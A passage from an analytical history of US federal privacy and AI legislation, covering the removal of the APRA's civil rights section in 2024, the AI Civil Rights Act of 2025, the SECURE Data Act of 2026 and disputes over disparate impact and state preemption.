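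The Committee does not appear to have answered Baker directly. Its June statement on the bill mentions neither Baker nor quotas. Baker and Brody agreed that the April definition of an algorithm was too broad. Baker complained that it could cover an old laptop running a spreadsheet.

### Why the section disappeared

Baker declared victory in *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote that there was "no doubt" that members and staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had been changing the bill in response to his posts, though he could not name any of these people. The timing fits his claim, particularly for the May redraft, which dropped the words "disparate impact" soon after he criticized them. Brody had not asked for that change but had asked in April for the narrower definition of an algorithm and the end of the advertising exception, so Baker's posts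 cannot explain the whole redraft.

Other accounts of the June removal point to bargaining between the parties. A spokesperson for the Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee told Nextgov/FCW that the provisions were removed because of partisan disagreements, and that Democrats would pursue them in other legislation. Joe Jones of the IAPP told The Record that "horse trading" was the likely cause. The news site Axios suggested that the cut may have been meant to satisfy House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who did not want the bill to regulate AI.

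Of these sources, only the spokesperson worked for people in the negotiations, and the spokesperson did not identify who had insisted on the cut. The accounts from Jones and Axios are inferences. All three accounts are compatible with Baker having some influence, since his posts could have given Republican members their arguments, but the evidence does not establish his claim that publicity forced the removal. Two Democrats, Pallone and Schakowsky, cosponsored the bill without the section, so Republicans did not act alone in the end.

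### The Committee's opposition

The Lawyers' Committee came out against the June draft on June 24 and urged members of Congress to vote against advancing it unless they restored the civil rights provisions and closed its privacy loopholes. It said the draft had dropped the ban on discrimination, the impact assessments, and the right to opt out of AI decisions about major opportunities such as housing and credit.

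The Committee objected that Republican and Democratic negotiators had already agreed on this language in the ADPPA and in the earlier APRA draft. It added that McMorris Rodgers's earlier proposal, the Control Our Data Act, had contained an anti-discrimination provision. This was a strong argument against treating the section as a late Democratic addition. But the Committee overstated its case when it claimed that the draft broke with every other significant consumer privacy bill of recent years, because the Republican SAFE DATA Act had not banned discriminatory data use.

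The Committee's other main objection was to the new exemption for data on a personal device, which it called a "massive loophole". It warned that companies could do "almost anything they want" with such data, and that the loophole would grow as phones became able to run more AI themselves. The statement did not mention the exemption's limits. The exemption applied only to data that a company collected, kept and processed solely on the device and did not transfer, so it would not cover browsing records that an app sent to its maker. The company also had to let the owner see, correct, delete and export the data, explain how to do so, and keep the data secure.

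The objection was sound within those limits. An app could build a detailed profile of its user on the phone and use it to choose advertisements without following the bill's rules on data minimization or advertising. The user could not sue under the bill. Restoring section 113 would not have changed this, because its ban on discrimination applied only to covered data, and the exemption excluded device data from that category.

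The Committee concluded that the draft was weaker than the state laws it would preempt, so it did not meet the condition Brody had set in April. The Committee did not name any of those laws in its statement. The claim is plausible for any state whose law covers data that never leaves the device, but the Committee did not show that the bill was weaker overall.

On June 25 the Committee joined 55 other organizations in signing The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), which listed Brody as one of three contacts. The groups demanded that McMorris Rodgers and Pallone postpone the markup and restore the civil rights and auditing provisions of section 113, and wrote that the bill should not advance unless both were done. They also complained that nobody had consulted them about the removal. The National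 Consumer Law Center (2024), which signed the letter, called the new draft "worse than no bill", partly because it would preempt state consumer laws and exempt credit bureaus and debt collectors.

### The canceled markup

The House Energy and Commerce Committee was due to consider the APRA and ten other bills on the morning of June 27. Minutes before the start, a Republican staff member announced that the meeting was canceled, according to the IAPP, which had sent people to watch. McMorris Rodgers's spokesperson declined to explain the cancellation to The Hill (*Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*).

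The best-documented explanation for the cancelled markup is opposition from Republican leaders. Scalise had said the day before that people had raised many concerns about the bill, including its private right of action, according to techyes' *House energy commerce committee cancels apra privacy bill markup*. The law firm Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* attributed the cancellation to Republican opposition to that right. Loeb & Loeb's *APRA-cadabra! Hopes for a federal privacy law are disappearing* (2024) noted reports that several House Republican leaders had threatened to kill the bill even if it got through the committee. If the civil rights section was cut from the June draft to win over those leaders, that did not work, because the draft kept the private right of action.

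Business groups also objected to the bill. Advertising organizations had attacked its limits on targeted advertising, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed the cancellation as a chance to change the language on preemption and private lawsuits. Schakowsky accused Republican leaders of doing the bidding of "Big Tech and special interests", but her accusation is not evidence of why they acted.

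The civil rights groups got the delay they wanted, but no published account shows that their letter caused it. H.R. 8818 never received a committee vote, and it expired, still without the civil rights section, when that Congress ended in January 2025.

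## Civil rights provisions in a separate AI bill and the SECURE Data Act, 2023 to 2026

Before the APRA appeared, the Committee proposed a law on algorithms that would not depend on a privacy bill. It released the model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act, on December 15, 2023, according to Tech Policy Press's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023). The Committee announced that the NAACP, the National Urban League and three other civil rights organizations had endorsed it. Damon Hewitt, the Committee's president, said legislators could adopt the bill "in whole, or at least in part".

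In November 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said AI legislation was months away. The Senate still had no clear framework the following March, as Miller noted in *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act* (2024), and the Lawyers' Committee was trying to supply one with its model bill. The Committee based the bill partly on earlier proposals such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, according to the summary in its *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), and kept it "tech-neutral" so that it would also cover generative AI. When senators published their own AI report in 2024, the Committee's *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect Civil Rights* criticized the report's proposals as inadequate and pointed to the model bill.

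Senator Edward Markey introduced the first AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, three months after House drafters cut the civil rights section from the APRA. Markey's bill expired at the end of that Congress. On December 2, 2025, he and four fellow Democrats, Representatives Yvette Clarke, Summer Lee, Ayanna Pressley and Pramila Jayapal, introduced a new version, numbered H.R. 6356 in the House.

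The Lawyers' Committee (2025) said the sponsors had introduced the bill "in partnership with" it, and its campaign page, *AI Civil Rights Act*, describes the Act as "championed by" the Committee. Neither phrase establishes who wrote the text, but the Committee's models very likely supplied much of the structure. The model bill and the 2025 bill both open with a title on civil rights, in which section 101 covers discrimination and section 102 covers reviews before deployment. The 2025 bill also repeats the 2019 model bill's presumption that an algorithm cannot be separated into components.

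### The 2025 bill and section 207 of the ADPPA

The Committee's website hosts a House draft of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), dated ten weeks before its introduction. The draft differs from section 207 on almost every point that the Committee or its allies had criticized.

| | ADPPA, as reported in 2022 | AI Civil Rights Act, 2025 draft |
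|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The ban does not name it | Expressly banned and defined |
| Who must assess algorithms | Any developer before deployment; large data holders every year | Developers and users of any size before deployment; users every year |
| Outside auditors | Not required | Required if the company's own first check finds plausible or actual harm |
| Who can sue | The FTC and states; individuals after a delay, and not over assessments | The FTC, states and individuals, including over assessments |
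| State law | Displaces many privacy laws, keeps civil rights laws | Keeps other state and local requirements |

The definition of disparate impact supplies what Baker found missing from the APRA. The mortgage company in the earlier example would have to show that the practice causing the gap in its approval rates was necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory interest". It would still lose if an alternative could serve that interest with a smaller gap. Unlike employment law, the draft does not require the alternative to serve the company equally well. Unless a court read in that requirement, the company might have to accept a somewhat less accurate model.

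A developer, or a business using an algorithm (a "deployer" in the draft), would first check whether the algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If not, the company would record its reasons and send them to the FTC. If so, it would have to hire an independent auditor before going ahead. This is close to the scheme that Brody proposed in April 2024, but weaker after deployment. A deployer's yearly review would need an auditor, and a description of any disparate impact, only if the deployer's own check found that the algorithm had caused harm, so a deployer that checked carelessly could avoid the audit. The effect of the first check would depend largely on FTC rules about what it must consider, which the agency would have two years to write.

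The audits would be far more public than under the ADPPA. Companies would have to post summaries on their websites, and the FTC would eventually publish the full documents in a searchable repository, with trade secrets and personal data removed.

Companies would also have to take reasonable measures against any harm an evaluation identified, and certify that the algorithm was unlikely to cause harm or disparate impact. The certification requirement raises a concern about incentives similar to Baker's, because the draft defines harm as any nontrivial adverse effect "on the basis of a protected characteristic," with no exception for justified effects. A lender whose outcomes differed between groups because of applicants' debts could defend itself against a disparate impact claim but still hesitate to certify its algorithm.

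The remedies are again on the scale of those in the 2019 model bill. A person who won could recover $15,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever was greater, and a court could add punitive damages. States could seek civil penalties of $15,000 per violation or 4% of the company's average annual revenue, whichever was greater. Individuals would have to give notice before suing, as under the ADPPA, and companies could not use contracts signed before a dispute to force people into arbitration or out of class actions.

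The draft is much broader than section 207 in some respects. It covers hiring, so it would apply to Amazon's résumé tool, and it lets the FTC enforce the Act against banks. It also protects more traits, including age, sexual orientation, immigration status and source of income.

Section 207 would have banned discriminatory uses of data by any method, but the 2025 draft applies only to machine learning and techniques of similar complexity, unless the FTC adds others by rule. The draft would prohibit an online shop from using a pricing model to charge women more, but it probably would not stop the shop from adding 10% to every order from a woman. The campaign page promises protection from AI discrimination in the criminal legal system, but the draft defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm for a commercial act. It would therefore cover a company that sold predictive policing software,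 but probably not the police department that used it.

The campaign page also says that mortgage algorithms denied Black applicants up to 80% more often than similar white applicants. The page gives no source, and a gap in denials does not by itself show that an algorithm caused it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. The Justice Department later concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) summarized the department's argument as a claim that the law forces employers to favor some groups over others. This claim is similar to Baker's quota argument.

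Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, rejects the argument. She replied that Title VII protects workers of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified disparities. The administration also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision about a congressional district that a state had drawn on the basis of race. Burrows considers the decision irrelevant to employment rules that do not mention race.

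The statute supports Burrows. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal it. Fourteen state attorneys general likewise told residents and businesses in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that these protections remain enforceable. The constitutional question is less settled. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether disparate impact law is consistent with equal protection.

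The agencies that would enforce these laws have shrunk. In *Remedies Abandoned*, a Human Rights Watch report, Walk (2026) found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its attorneys since January 2025. The EEOC had its smallest staff in over 40 years.

A new federal provision would therefore have to define disparate impact in its own text and give states and individuals the means to enforce it when federal agencies will not. In 2022, the ADPPA's drafters could have the FTC forward evidence of discrimination to other agencies and expect one of them to act on it. They could also borrow "otherwise makes unavailable" from the Fair Housing Act and leave disparate impact to the courts. Today's agencies would probably read that phrase as narrowly as they could.

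The 2025 bill does both, but it still leaves important details to the FTC. The FTC would decide when people could choose to have a human make a decision instead of an algorithm, and when they could appeal an algorithm's decision to a human. Until it wrote those rules, people could make little use of either right. No wording could protect the bill from a Supreme Court ruling against disparate impact itself, but its severability clause would preserve the separate ban on other discrimination.

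### The SECURE Data Act

On April 22, 2026, Republicans from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's privacy working group introduced the SECURE Data Act, a comprehensive privacy bill, as Mayer Brown reported in *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). The Data Foundation (2026) welcomed the bill, H.R. 8413, and noted that a companion bill on financial data came out at the same time.

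The SECURE Data Act would let people see, correct, delete and move their personal data. They could also opt out of its sale, its use for targeted advertising, and its use in automated systems that make high-stakes decisions about housing, credit or jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act*. Companies would need permission to use sensitive data such as race. The bill has no private right of action, so government agencies would enforce it, and it would preempt state privacy laws.

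The opt-out is the provision in the bill closest to the Committee's demands, and it resembles a right in the April 2024 draft of the APRA. It would do little about discrimination. An applicant to the mortgage company could keep her data out of the model, but the model could still produce the same gap among applicants who did not opt out. Someone who never learned that a model was involved would have no reason to opt out. The bill has no counterpart to the ban or the assessments in section 207.

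Supporters argue that the bill would make privacy law uniform across the country. The Reason Foundation, in *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026), told a House subcommittee that state laws impose inconsistent duties on companies and protect consumers unevenly. The Washington Examiner article adds that the bill copies a framework that both conservative and liberal states have adopted, and would extend it to 150 million people whose states have no such law. Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way, in *Third Way Statement on SECURE Data Act*, also welcomed an end to the patchwork of state laws, but said the bill "doesn't finish the job".

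At the subcommittee's June 3 hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, testified that passing the bill would be worse than passing no federal privacy law (EPIC, 2026). Consumer Reports had already said that the bill fell "far short" and contrasted it with the progress states had made.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights made the fullest civil rights objection in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026). In 2025, it had told the Republican working group that a privacy bill without civil rights protections would not prevent the worst abuses of personal data. In the June letter, it repeated this point and said that the new bill would allow algorithmic discrimination and digital redlining, unlike the bipartisan bill that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved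 in 2022.

It also objected to the bill's reliance on consent. Companies could offer better service to people who gave up more data, and the bill would not ban manipulative consent screens. The definition of sensitive data leaves out inferences, so a company that worked out a customer's religion from her purchases might not need permission to use it. The Leadership Conference said that even where the bill required permission, broad exceptions for purposes such as product development and internal research would undermine that requirement.

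The Leadership Conference concluded that the bill would "leave people worse off". That is plausible for people in states with strong privacy laws, but harder to defend for the 150 million who have no comparable rights now. They would gain some rights, though their states could no longer give them stronger ones.

That letter represents only the Leadership Conference's position. The Committee does not appear to have taken a public position on the SECURE Data Act. Its list of *Sign-On Letters & Statements* for 2026 ends in March, before the bill was introduced, so the bill's absence from the list is weak evidence. The bill fails the tests that the Committee applied to the APRA in June 2024, so the Committee probably would not support it.

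### State law, then and now

The Committee has opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws. In June 2025, it joined seven other civil rights organizations in opposing a Senate budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, according to its *Sign-On Letters & Statements* (2025). That November, it and more than 250 groups opposed a plan to preempt state and local AI rules through the annual defense bill. They argued that states had filled urgent gaps left by federal inaction in areas such as housing, health care, policing and employment.

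Hewitt took the same side in a September 2026 essay that presents state law as critical to holding technology companies accountable and protecting civil rights. The Leadership Conference's technology center published the essay in *Our Tech, Our Future* (2026), a collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues.

When it endorsed the ADPPA in 2022, the Committee accepted the loss of many state privacy rules. That endorsement can be reconciled with its later position. The Center for American Progress (2025) cites both the ADPPA and the APRA as examples of careful preemption, because they would have displaced only certain state privacy laws. The 2025 proposals would have removed state AI rules without replacing them with comparable federal protections, and by then federal agencies were pulling back from disparate impact. A state attorney general who can still bring a disparate impact case therefore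 matters more to the Committee now than in 2022.

The Lawyers' Committee has given up less in the AI Civil Rights Act, which it championed, than in the ADPPA, which it accepted. The AI Civil Rights Act would set a floor for states to build on, as Whitford reported in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (2025). The ADPPA's preemption clause was one of the concessions made for Republican votes, and a bill without such concessions has little chance in a Republican House.

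H.R. 6356 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *H.R. 6356* showed no further action as of June 2026. Neither it nor the SECURE Data Act is known to have become law by December 2026. Preemption also remained in dispute. In June 2026, more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), while civil rights advocates attacked a separate federal AI bill. On December 2, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were arguing over the issue.
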